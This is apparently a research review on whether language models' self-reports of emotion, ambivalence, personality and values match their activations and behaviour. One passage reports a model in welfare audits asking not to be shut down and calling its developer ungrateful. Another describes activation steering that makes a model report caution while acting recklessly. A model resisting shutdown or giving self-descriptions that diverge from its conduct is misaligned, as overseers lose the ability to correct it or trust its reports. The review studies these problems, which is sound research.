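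Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added a direction for pain to the activations of open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed and what. He also showed each model its altered answer without the injected direction. The model's reports under injection could count as evidence of access to the state itself only if they were more accurate than its reports from reading the altered answer.

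The models almost never passed. Ferrara tested Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen2.5-7B with three wordings and four injection strengths, for a total of 36 combinations. In 35 of them, the models never named pain. In the other, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, but also in 3 of 120 when it saw only its altered text. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 steered trials. When the direction stayed active while the models answered, they still named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of trials at about the strength used in earlier work.

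Yet a probe of the activations just before the models answered could tell pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy. With a small trained add-on, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models also learned to report the right state on every new task. Ferrara trained the add-on using text that was identical whatever state he had injected, so the models could only have got the answer from their activations. The models could therefore use this information in their answers, but their ordinary training had not taught them to.

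The label "pain" may be wrong, because when Ferrara had models complete the phrase "I feel" with the pain direction applied, they wrote words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never a word for physical pain. A model that didn't call this state pain may therefore have been right. But a wrong label for pain wouldn't explain why the models also failed to name sadness and fear, or why they usually said that nothing had changed.

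These results seem to conflict with the finding that steering moves numeric ratings. Part of the explanation may be that a rating can shift by half a point, while a category stays the same until the evidence for another one outweighs it. Ferrara found some support for this in the probabilities behind the answers. Injecting joy or calm often made the matching word slightly more likely without making it the answer, though this didn't happen with pain or sadness. This is a reason for the ambivalence test to use a scale and record the probabilities, instead of asking a model a yes-or-no question about whether it is torn.

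### Numeric self-ratings in welfare assessments

These problems matter in practice because at least one large developer already publishes such ratings. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude has morally relevant experiences, and it assesses the possible welfare of new models before releasing them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes automated interviews in which another Claude model asked Mythos 5 about its circumstances, such as its view of being retired. There were 41 questions, with about 40 interviews on each. When a question touched on something potentially negative, the interviewer asked Mythos 5 to rate its overall sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), with 4 as neutral. The average rating was 4.51.

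Anthropic compared these ratings with 57 probes for emotion concepts. Across the interviews, the probe for "refreshed" correlated most strongly with the rating, at .40, and the probe for "exasperated" correlated at −.37. Both correlations have the expected sign, and they come from a model far more capable than the ones in *Don't Ask*. But .40 is the strongest of 57 correlations, so the typical one must be weaker. Anthropic read the probes during the turn in which the model gave its rating, which corresponds to Martorell and Bianchi's "after" score, so the correlations do not show whether the rating reflected anything present before the question.

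Anthropic also found that the emotion probes gave more positive readings when it opened a question by explaining that the interview came from its model welfare team. The wording of a question can therefore influence an internal measure, so researchers have to report the exact prompt for a probe score just as they do for a rating.

The ratings are fairly consistent. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reported an average rating of 4.41 from about 25 interviews per question. Interviewers who pushed for a positive or a negative answer changed the average rating by 0.69 points, compared with 0.85 for Mythos 5. Another model rated the similarity of Mythos 5.1's positions across interviews at 7.5 out of 10, where 8 means "essentially the same position". In November, Mowshowitz wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the welfare assessment of the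 latest version contained few surprises.

This consistency is evidence of a stable disposition to give certain answers. It doesn't show that the answers track an internal state, because training could produce the same mild optimism in every interview. 94 per cent of Mythos 5.1's own responses mentioned this possibility, though Anthropic suspects this is because the model's training data includes discussions of the problem, not because of any advanced self-awareness.

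However, Mythos 5 gave lower self-ratings than usual when Anthropic asked the interview questions at the end of three long conversations, which an automated auditor had set up as therapy sessions. The model had drifted from its usual character in all three. In one it complained that Anthropic was ungrateful, and in another it asked not to be shut down. Anthropic chose these conversations as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common such drift is, and its wider audits suggest that it is rare. But the lower ratings show that the model's answers in fresh interviews can differ from those it gives elsewhere.

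### Asking a model how conflicted it is

If Martorell and Bianchi's results on mood extend to ambivalence, a model's answer to "how conflicted are you about zoos?" may use a real internal signal that the question helped to produce. Asking people can also make them feel more torn, by bringing both sides to mind at once, but it can do so by bringing out evaluations they already held. This is harder to establish for a model, and the mood results don't show whether it is true.

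A model could in principle represent happiness during a conversation before anyone asks about it. But in a new conversation it may have no activations to do with zoos until somebody mentions them, even if training has given it a stable stance that appears whenever they come up. For attitudes, comparing activations before and after a question would therefore be misleading. A better comparison is between a question about conflict and an ordinary request on the same subject, such as help with planning a school trip to a zoo. If a probe for conflict scored the same objects similarly in both settings, the question would probably be revealing a stance rather than creating one.

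Neither *Don't Ask* nor Ferrara's experiments included a probe for conflict. Researchers could build one the same way as the happiness probe, by having a model answer questions as a character who is torn and as one who is fully decided. The probe would need careful validation, because a model playing a torn character would probably write "on the one hand" often, and the probe might learn to detect not conflict but the balanced prose that many models write about politics anyway.

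A single probe running from sad to happy would have the same midpoint problem as a bipolar scale. Kaplan's remedy should work here too, with one probe that separates positive from neutral text and another that separates negative from neutral. A researcher could read both probes while the model helps to plan the zoo trip, put the scores on a common scale, and enter them into the similarity-intensity formula. This would measure potential ambivalence without self-report.

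Such a measure would also help check split ratings, which come from questions and may have the same weakness as the question about conflict. Asking the questions in separate sessions doesn't remove this weakness, because each question still changes the activations behind its own answer. If split ratings and felt ambivalence agreed with each other but not with the probes, both would probably reflect how the model answers rating questions.

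## Questionnaire answers compared with what models do

A self-rating that doesn't match a model's activations could still be useful if it predicted what the model does. A developer could then ask a model how cautious it is instead of watching it handle thousands of requests. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested this by comparing models' self-descriptions with their behavior. None of them asked about ambivalence, but their results bear on how far to trust a model's answer to "How conflicted are you about zoos?", because that answer is also a self-description.

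### Personality scores and behavioural tasks

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used two questionnaires written for people. One measures the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other measures self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour and pursue goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts (the instructions that come before a conversation) and three temperatures.

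The researchers first compared six small models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. After this training, their answers varied about 40 per cent less on the Big Five and 45 per cent less on self-regulation. Their answers also scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism.

Han and colleagues then gave behavioural tasks to 12 instruction-trained models, ranging from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. To measure risk-taking, they asked how many of 32 face-down cards a model would turn over, when each good card added points and a bad card subtracted points and ended the game. To measure sycophancy, they had a model answer a moral dilemma, told it that the user favoured the opposite answer, and checked whether it switched. They used factual questions to measure honesty in two ways, by comparing a model's confidence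 with its accuracy and by checking whether it gave the same confidence when asked again. To measure stereotyping, they adapted a word-association test.

Research on people predicts how most of the traits should relate to each task. Extraverts tend to take more risks, for example, and agreeable people tend to be more sycophantic. In the models, about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those went in the same direction as in people, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Across all links, significant or not, the matching share ranged from 45 per cent for neuroticism to 62 per cent for agreeableness. Qwen3 235B reached 82 per cent and was the only model clearly above chance, but with 12 models tested, one such result could itself be chance.

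The results for individual models are weaker evidence than they seem, because they depend on differences between separate runs of the same model, which have little reason to match. Matching runs shared a system prompt and temperature, but the analysis adjusted for both, leaving mostly random variation. Pooling the models reduces this problem, but the pooled results aren't consistent either. Higher self-rated agreeableness went with more sycophancy among the six large models and less among the six small ones.

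In another experiment, the researchers avoided the problem by changing the self-descriptions themselves. They told models to be agreeable, using three prompting methods from earlier research, and then tested whether a model's scores predicted that it had received the instruction. Self-rated agreeableness predicted this very strongly, with standardised coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4. Sycophancy predicted it weakly and inconsistently, with coefficients from −0.05 to 0.32. Similarly, telling models to be disciplined raised their self-rated self-regulation but had no detectable effect on how many cards they turned over.

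An instruction can therefore change how a model describes itself without much changing how it behaves. But the sycophancy result can be read another way, because a compassionate character might have good reason to stick to its answer about whether to sacrifice somebody's life, whatever the user thinks.

### Questions written for language models

The Big Five questionnaires could be failing because they ask about traits that differ between people, while models may differ in other ways. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tests this with 300 new items about habits that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The other 60 described a situation and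 offered four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

Contreras then used factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Five groups emerged from the statements, and 100 of the 240 statements fitted clearly into one of them:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
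- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: refusing ambiguous requests and showing caution
- boldness: being original, confident and opinionated
- verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

The scores were highly repeatable. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated with scores from the last 15 at .965 or higher on every factor.

To sample the models' behavior, Contreras gave each one 20 everyday requests five times, producing 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five qualities. Three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) each judged all the replies except those from their own developer's models.

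The table gives correlations across the 25 models. The last column shows the highest correlation that random error would allow between self-report and people's ratings, calculated from the reliability of both. People's ratings were noisy, with reliabilities between .31 and .62.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Ceiling for self-report and people |
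|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .68 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .55 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .78 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .70 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .56 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

People and model judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports barely correlated with people's ratings (average correlation .09, 95 per cent interval −.07 to .18).

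Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness. People's ratings were most reliable on this factor and agreed best with the judges' ratings, so the models evidently did differ in how cautious they were. Yet the models' self-reports correlated slightly negatively with the ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

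Borrowed human traits therefore can't fully explain the gap. It might also arise because questionnaires cover general habits while tasks test specific ones. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by deriving its scenarios from the questionnaire statements. Across 25 models and four traits, self-reports still often failed to predict how the models ranked in the scenarios.

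### Verbosity and responsiveness

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is 71 per cent of the ceiling, so most of the shortfall from a perfect match could be noise in people's ratings. Contreras points out that people's descriptions of themselves best match how others describe them when a trait is easy to observe and carries little praise or blame. Adding unrequested extras meets both conditions. Caution is also easy to observe, but training may teach models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how they behave.

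With only 25 models, the interval around the .40 correlation runs from −.18 to .70, and confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Comparing the models on each request separately gives somewhat firmer evidence. The correlation between self-reported and rated verbosity was positive for 13 of the 20 requests and averaged .22, more than chance would explain. The self-reports don't seem to reflect length, since they correlated at only .12 with words per reply. They correlated at .35 with how often a model offered to do more.

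Responsiveness is more puzzling, because self-reports agreed much better with the model judges (.53) than with people (.18), even though the judges and people agreed with each other at .59. Part of the difference may be noise, because the judges rated all 100 replies from each model, while people rated between 7 and 19 of them. But correcting for the noise raises the correlation with people only to .26. Adjusting for the replies' length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the self-reports' agreement with the judges to .67 rather than removing it.

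Contreras suggests that similar training gave the judges and the models that answered the questionnaire a common standard for how a helpful assistant should sound. A model that describes itself in line with this standard may also write in a way that other models reward and people don't notice. This explanation is speculative, because the difference between .53 and .18 was only just significant (p = .04) and would not be significant after correcting for the five factors tested. An earlier analysis showed stronger evidence, but Contreras found that it had failed to reverse-score some items before averaging them.

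A researcher who checked the responsiveness scale only against model judges would have concluded that it worked. A test of ambivalence that uses other models to score a model's advice could mislead researchers in the same way, so people should rate at least a sample of the replies.

### Stated principles and concrete choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote 23 general questions about principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked each in 11 wordings. They also wrote 124 concrete situations, each with two options, one matching each of the competing principles.

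For each principle that a model favoured in general, they calculated:

deviation = |share of situations in which it followed the principle − share of general questions in which it chose the principle|

A model that chose pay according to contribution in 9 of 11 general questions but in 5 of 10 situations would have a deviation of |.50 − .82|, or .32. The average deviation was .371 for GPT-4.1 and .355 for Gemini. The researchers left Claude out because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions despite being told to choose.

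In one example, GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five and steered a car into one pedestrian to save five others, but would not steer it into two. In another, it chose the better-looking partner for a man called Peter and the richer one for a woman called Kate, although the descriptions were otherwise the same. It justified its choice for Kate by citing compatibility and didn't mention her sex.

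Some of these deviations aren't inconsistencies. Someone can accept killing one person to save five but refuse to kill two, without contradicting themselves. The general question about dating asked what "people" prioritise, so the answer may not have been the model's own preference. Random error also inflates the average deviations, because absolute differences can't cancel out. With 11 general questions and about five situations per principle, a model that answered everything at random would still have an average deviation of about .2.

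Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a model's choice in a story reveals little because the choice has no consequences. They asked 20 models to pick one of two tasks and then carry it out. When choosing which question to answer, the models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgements, and avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. More capable models were less likely to choose in circles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Wang and colleagues didn't compare these choices with self-reports, but they show that a model can have stable preferences among tasks, which its self-reports could be tested against. It is debatable whether having to do a task matters to a model in the way a consequence matters to a person.

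The size of the gap also depends on whether a model has to choose between values. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in 3,000 dilemmas, and correlated each model's two rankings. When both parts forced a choice, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about .2. It rose to about .7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract part and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. When they also allowed such answers in the dilemmas, many models gave them so often that their correlations fell to around zero or below.

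The rise to .7 resembles the finding that people's attitudes can predict their behaviour better when the attitudes aren't ambivalent. Leaving out the comparisons in which a model didn't lean either way made its ranking match its choices better. However, the answers "equal" and "depends" are as ambiguous as the midpoint of a bipolar scale, and they could also mean that the model has learned not to take sides.

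### Short answers and long ones

Models usually answer questionnaires with a number or a letter, but most of their users want several paragraphs. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether models express the same values in both formats. They used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families, before and after training to follow instructions or human preferences.

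For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should publicly disclose her health status. The data set links each action to a set of values. For example, it links disclosure to honesty and courage, and silence to privacy and independence. An algorithm designed to rank players in team games then used all of a model's choices to estimate how strongly the model favoured each of 301 values.

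For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the values they treated as most important. GPT-4o identified the values behind each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it tended to appear.

The values inferred from short and long answers correlated only weakly, and training improved the match modestly. The values in five-argument answers matched those in longer answers less well than the values in 10- and 20-argument answers matched each other. But when the researchers repeated the same long task, most of the models gave significantly consistent rankings.

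Differences in scoring could explain some of the mismatch. Scoring a model's choice credits every value linked to the chosen action, even values that played no part in the choice, whereas scoring the order of the arguments can separate those values. The models were also small, so the result may not hold for the much larger ones in use in late 2026.

### Repeatable answers that don't predict conduct

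A measure is reliable if it gives nearly the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what the researcher wants to know, which here is how a model tends to behave. Low reliability limits validity, as the ceilings in Contreras's data show, but high reliability doesn't ensure it. Contreras's scores correlated with themselves at .965 or more, but with people's ratings of the models at an average of only .09. A model that has learned one description of itself will repeat it whether or not it is accurate.

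*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found that models behaved consistently. When its researchers split their behavioural tests in half, the profiles from the two halves correlated at .933. This makes it harder to attribute the gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour to erratic conduct. Questionnaire scores still differed from behavioural scores by an average of 22.7 percentage points. The largest difference was in acting rashly under strong emotion, which models often reported more of than they showed. However, a difference in level is weaker evidence of a mismatch than a low correlation, because a habit of agreeing with statements could raise the questionnaire scores without changing how the models rank.

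The format of the questions is harder to rule out as a cause. Contreras's 60 situations asked models which of four responses they would be most likely to give, so the answers were also self-reports. The models' scores from the situations and from rated statements about the same habits had an average correlation of −.07. The two kinds of self-report therefore agreed no better with each other than self-reports agreed with conduct. Differences in question format may explain part of the apparent gap between what models write about themselves and what they do. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the specificity of the questions and whether the model can still see its self-report when it acts also matter.

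For ambivalence, this means a model could give the same answer to "how conflicted are you about zoos?" in every session, even if that answer didn't predict its advice on zoos. Repeating the questions also wouldn't remove a mismatch caused by the different formats of the felt questions and the split scales.

### Differences between models and differences between objects

Contreras's .09 comes from comparing models with each other, so it doesn't settle whether two measures would agree across objects within one model.

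Suppose model A reports a conflict of 6 about zoos and 2 about libraries, and its split ratings give similarity-intensity scores of 3 and −1. Model B reports 4 and 0, and its scores are 5 and 1. Within each model, both measures are higher for zoos than for libraries. But for either object, model A reports more conflict than model B and has a lower similarity-intensity score.

Real data could follow this pattern if models differ less from each other than objects do. Wang and colleagues found that models had similar preferences among types of question, with a median rank correlation of about .79 between pairs of models. Comparing such similar models covers only a narrow range of dispositions, which usually lowers a correlation. A model's self-reports might therefore distinguish well between tasks it tends to choose and tasks it tends to avoid, but still be useless for distinguishing it from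 other models.

The comparisons of values by Mahajan and colleagues and by Nair and Wang are closer to what a test of ambivalence needs, because each correlates scores for many values within one model. The correlations range from weak or negative to about .7, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked the questions. That range is too wide to predict what a test of ambivalence would find.

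None of these studies measured felt or potential ambivalence, so they also can't show which would better predict a model's behavior. If models' self-reports are generally poor guides to what they do, that is a reason to doubt both measures, since the separate positive and negative ratings used to calculate potential ambivalence are self-reports too. It is a weaker reason to doubt a potential ambivalence score that researchers compute from a model's choices or advice.

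The results also don't show that the gap is wider in models than in people. Han and colleagues took the expected direction of each link from earlier research on people, but they didn't give people the same questionnaires and tasks. Contreras's human participants rated the models' replies but never described themselves. To compare the gaps, researchers would have to ask people about their own habits, collect their replies to the same 20 requests, and have the same raters judge both sets of replies without knowing which came from a model.

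## When a model's self-reports predict its behaviour

The earlier personality studies may have missed a real link between what models report and what they do because they used broad personality scores and tested behaviour in a new conversation. Broad scores predict specific acts poorly even in people, and a model in a new conversation can't see how it described itself in the last one. Rafal Kocielnik and co-workers varied both features in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They found that self-reports can predict a model's behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, but mostly when the questions are about that specific behaviour and are still in the conversation when the model acts.

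### Questions about one action

The researchers took their specific questions from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which Icek Ajzen published in 1991. The theory treats the intention to do something as the most direct cause of doing it. *The utility of the integrated behavior change model* lists three influences on that intention: a person's attitude to the action, the social pressure they perceive (the subjective norm), and how easy or hard they expect the action to be (perceived behavioural control). Researchers who use the theory match each question to the behaviour they will measure by naming the behaviour's target, action, context and time.

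A typical item from the personality questionnaire is "I see myself as someone who is talkative". One of the specific items begins "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" and then refers to the next 20 rounds of a named card game.

Specific questions predict people's behaviour moderately well. *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) pooled 185 studies and found that the theory accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Kocielnik's team took their human benchmark, a correlation of about .47 between intention and behaviour, from the same review. Other meta-analyses found similar correlations, .41 for exercise (*Inconsistency between words and deeds*) and .45 for food (*The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*). Broad personality traits predict specific acts less well, with correlations that rarely exceed .20.

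### Four tasks and 27 settings

The team tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, on four tasks. For each task they wrote questions about two strategies.

| Task | What the model does | Strategies it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, in 20 rounds | Loss-averse; gain-seeking |
| Sycophancy | Answers 52 moral dilemmas, then answers each again after the user suggests the opposite | Independent judgement; deferring when uncertain |
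| Honesty | Answers 30 factual questions and rates its confidence twice | Calibrated confidence; stable confidence |
| Implicit bias | Sorts words between two social groups | Unbiased; fast and intuitive |

For each strategy, a model rated 13 statements from 1 to 7. The researchers paired these ratings with a score for how well the model's behaviour fitted that strategy. Turning over few cards therefore scored high for the loss-averse strategy and low for the gain-seeking one. The statements and tasks included no instruction to be consistent.

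The researchers repeated this under 27 settings, using every combination of three temperatures, three random seeds and three system prompts. One system prompt was empty, and the others were "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". With two strategies, this gave 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour for each model and task. They correlated the pairs within each model and averaged the correlations across models.

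### When the model can see its answers

When the self-report and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of .40 with behaviour, excluding implicit bias, which is close to the human benchmark. The correlation was .67 for honesty, using questions about attitude, and .47 for sycophancy and .22 for risk-taking, using questions about intention.

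The researchers had also matched a part of the theory to each task in advance, but for two tasks that part predicted behaviour less well than intention did. Subjective norm correlated with sycophancy at .19, and perceived control with risk-taking at .14. The average correlation across all four tasks also varied widely between models. It was .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had reported.

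The personality questionnaire barely predicted behaviour. On each of the same three tasks, the most predictive trait correlated with behaviour at only .06 or .07. Of 88 correlations between traits and tasks, three were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

However, the personality questions had little chance of predicting behaviour in this test. When the researchers gave a model the questionnaire twice under the same setting, the variation in its trait scores barely correlated between the two runs (.01 to .10), so the differences between settings were mostly noise. The specific questions had an advantage because each model rated two strategies and could consistently prefer one.

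### When it can't

The researchers then put the self-report and the task in separate conversations, and the task did not mention a strategy. The table shows how the link between self-reports and behaviour changed. The last two columns show how closely a model's self-reports in one arrangement matched its self-reports in the other under the same setting, and how closely its behaviour matched.

| Task | Link, same conversation | Link, separate conversations | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behaviour |
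|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

The link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy but mostly remained for honesty. For risk-taking, the link was already weak, and its drop could be due to chance.

Across the four tasks combined, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from .75 to .65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from .38 to .66. Qwen3 235B fell from .72 to −.14.

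Even the result for honesty came mainly from a few models. In separate conversations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was .97 for Llama 3.3 70B, .95 for Qwen3 235B and .86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but .15 or less for seven others. The average of .53 is close to hardly any of the models' results. Qwen's self-reports predicted its behaviour almost perfectly on this task, even though they no longer did so overall.

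### Earlier text that steers later behaviour

The consistency columns help explain what went wrong with sycophancy. Models described themselves in much the same way whether or not a task followed, but they behaved differently when they hadn't answered the questions first. They gave in to the user on 55 per cent of dilemmas in fresh conversations, compared with 43 per cent after rating statements about deferring and almost none after rating statements about independent judgement.

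Risk-taking also changed with the questions. Models turned over an average of 8.9 cards in fresh conversations, 8.1 after questions about a loss-averse strategy and 18.9 after questions about a gain-seeking one.

Kocielnik's team distinguish two reasons why a model's self-report might match its behaviour. Both might have a common cause, such as training that makes the model both endorse calibrated confidence and express it. Or earlier text in the conversation might influence what the model does next, which the researchers call priming. If the self-report and the behaviour are measured in separate sessions, a link due to priming should disappear, because the earlier text is no longer present, but a link due to a common cause should remain.

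By this reasoning, priming produced the same-conversation link for sycophancy, while for honesty and implicit bias a common cause may influence both the ratings and behaviour. The researchers support this by comparing how much the choice of strategy changed each. For sycophancy, it changed behaviour by 7.5 standard deviations and the attitude ratings by only 0.9, whereas for implicit bias it changed behaviour by 0.7 and the ratings by 3.0.

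It isn't clear which part of the earlier text changes a model's behaviour. The model might match its behaviour to its own answers, or a page of questions about independent judgement might serve as a hint about how to behave. The personality questionnaire changed behaviour too, although it mentions no strategy. After completing it, models gave in on only 17 per cent of dilemmas and turned over 13.2 cards, so they probably weren't only following strategies named in the questions.

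Questions can also affect what people do later. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) pooled 116 tests and found that asking people to state their intentions or predict their behaviour had a small positive effect on that behaviour (0.24 standard deviations). In one example, asking students about their intentions to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 per cent. In a commentary on the paper, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) point out that another review reached a different conclusion and consider the case for using the effect in public health limited.

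Some of the human benchmark may come from this effect, because researchers can't make people forget a questionnaire. With a model, they can remove every trace of the questions by opening a new conversation.

### Personas steady the answers but don't restore the link

Changing the temperature or seed doesn't give a model an identity that persists between conversations. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 30 personas, short character descriptions that they placed in the system prompt of both conversations. The characters included a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians.

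Personas made self-reports more consistent. The correlation between a model's ratings in the two arrangements rose from .62 to .76 for attitude, from .53 to .67 for intention, and from .01 to .61 for openness, one of the personality traits.

These steadier self-reports did not predict behaviour any better. In separate conversations, the link between self-report and behaviour fell from .53 to .38 for honesty and barely changed for risk-taking (.10) and implicit bias (−.63). For sycophancy it rose from −.07 to .09, which may be chance. No model without a clear link gained one, and the link weakened in both models that already had one.

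The personas also allowed a fairer test of the personality questionnaire, because trait scores such as openness now varied in a repeatable way. In separate conversations, the best traits still correlated with behaviour at only −.07 to .07. In a shared conversation, openness correlated with risk-taking at .21, about as well as broad traits correlate with behaviour in people, but the researchers consider this only suggestive.

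One reason for the failure may be the choice of characters. The researchers picked descriptions whose wording differed as much as possible, and there is no obvious reason why a discus thrower should give in to users more often than a bus driver. But when Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, which bears directly on sycophancy, self-reports also changed far more than behaviour.

People show a weaker version of this gap. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a paper on vaccination in Hong Kong, cites a review of 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions. In those experiments, a medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

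### What the correlations are made of

The figure of .40 comes from comparing 54 runs of the same model, whereas the human benchmark it resembles comes from comparing people with each other. A seed only fixes the random choices, and none of the three system prompts describes a character, so running the 27 settings is closer to asking one person the same questions 27 times than to asking 27 people.

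If the settings barely change a model's disposition, most of the systematic variation must come from the two strategies. The researchers' plots for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias show this, with the points in two separate clusters, one for each strategy, and no smooth trend within either. Self-reports and behaviour rise together within a strategy only for risk-taking.

Two clusters of points can produce a strong correlation. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort words without bias at 6 and its intention to sort them quickly and intuitively at 4, then sorts them by stereotype every time. That behaviour scores .1 for fit with the unbiased strategy and .9 for fit with the intuitive one. All the points lie near (6, .1) or (4, .9), so the correlation is close to −1. But the model's intentions and bias never changed, so the correlation can't show that a change in one goes with a change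 in the other.

To check for this kind of problem, the researchers tested whether a larger difference in intention between the two strategies in each setting went with a larger difference in behaviour. The correlation rose to .46 for risk-taking, was −.02 for sycophancy, and changed from strongly negative to weakly positive (.16) for implicit bias. For honesty, they don't rely on this check because calibrated and stable confidence aren't opposites. So the risk-taking correlation, the smallest of the original ones, has the best support as evidence that self-reports and behaviour vary together within a shared conversation.

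The small number of models also makes the results less precise than they appear. The published 95 per cent interval for the average of .40 is .37 to .43, but it treats all the runs as independent. When the researchers allowed for similarity between runs of the same model, the interval was .09 to .98 for sycophancy and .06 to .89 for honesty.

Treating implicit bias differently from the other tasks needs its own justification. The researchers count 41 of 77 correlations in a shared conversation as significant and in line with theory. Eight of the 41 are negative correlations on implicit bias, whereas nine significant negative correlations on the other tasks count as failures.

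The researchers argue that implicit associations lie outside deliberate control, and that people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But in people the correlation between stated and implicit bias is usually weak and positive, at about .15 to .25, and only occasionally negative. The researchers also describe the task as a negative control, a task where the theory's usual positive link should be absent. A correlation of zero would fit that description better than −.59 does.

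Extra effort also doesn't easily explain why the models sorted the words almost identically in separate conversations, where no questionnaire came first and nothing prompted them to suppress a bias. The simpler explanation is that they endorse unbiased sorting but sort by stereotype anyway. That is a good reason not to rely on a model's account of its biases, but it doesn't support the claim that self-reports predict behaviour.

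### A match without a common cause

A positive link between a model's self-reports and its behaviour might not have a single internal cause, even if it holds when the two are measured in separate conversations. Training could teach a model to describe itself as cautious and, independently, to act cautiously. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for a shared cause in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They steered each model by adding the same direction to its activations while it answered questionnaires and while it played two risk games, one with cards and one with balloons.

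A direction's effect depended on how the researchers had built it. Directions based on descriptions of bold or cautious people, or on general personality profiles, clearly changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none. Directions based on a model's own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on self-reports. These directions kept only 7 per cent of their effect when the researchers switched to the other game.

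Directions based on instructions, such as to turn over as many cards as possible, changed both self-reports and behaviour. However, much of their effect on behaviour came from a general push towards larger quantities. After the researchers removed that push and similar cues, 32 per cent of the effect remained.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction that changed self-reports with one that changed behaviour. They could make a model report more appetite for risk while taking less, or the reverse, in 69 to 89 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. Someone who can alter a model's activations could therefore make it sound cautious while it acts recklessly. But the experiment covers only risk-taking, where the link between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations was already only .12. It doesn't show whether the same would happen with honesty, the best candidate for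 a positive link that comes from a common cause.

A self-report can also match behaviour because a model knows how AI systems usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine behavioural evaluations. In one, they measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in a range of academic subjects when the user pushed back. They asked the model to predict its rate for each subject and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

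Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour. The average correlation between these predictions and the models' actual behaviour was .04 when the models saw only a description of the situation, and .24 when they saw the exact test questions. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted each model's behaviour just as well (.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted it better (.35).

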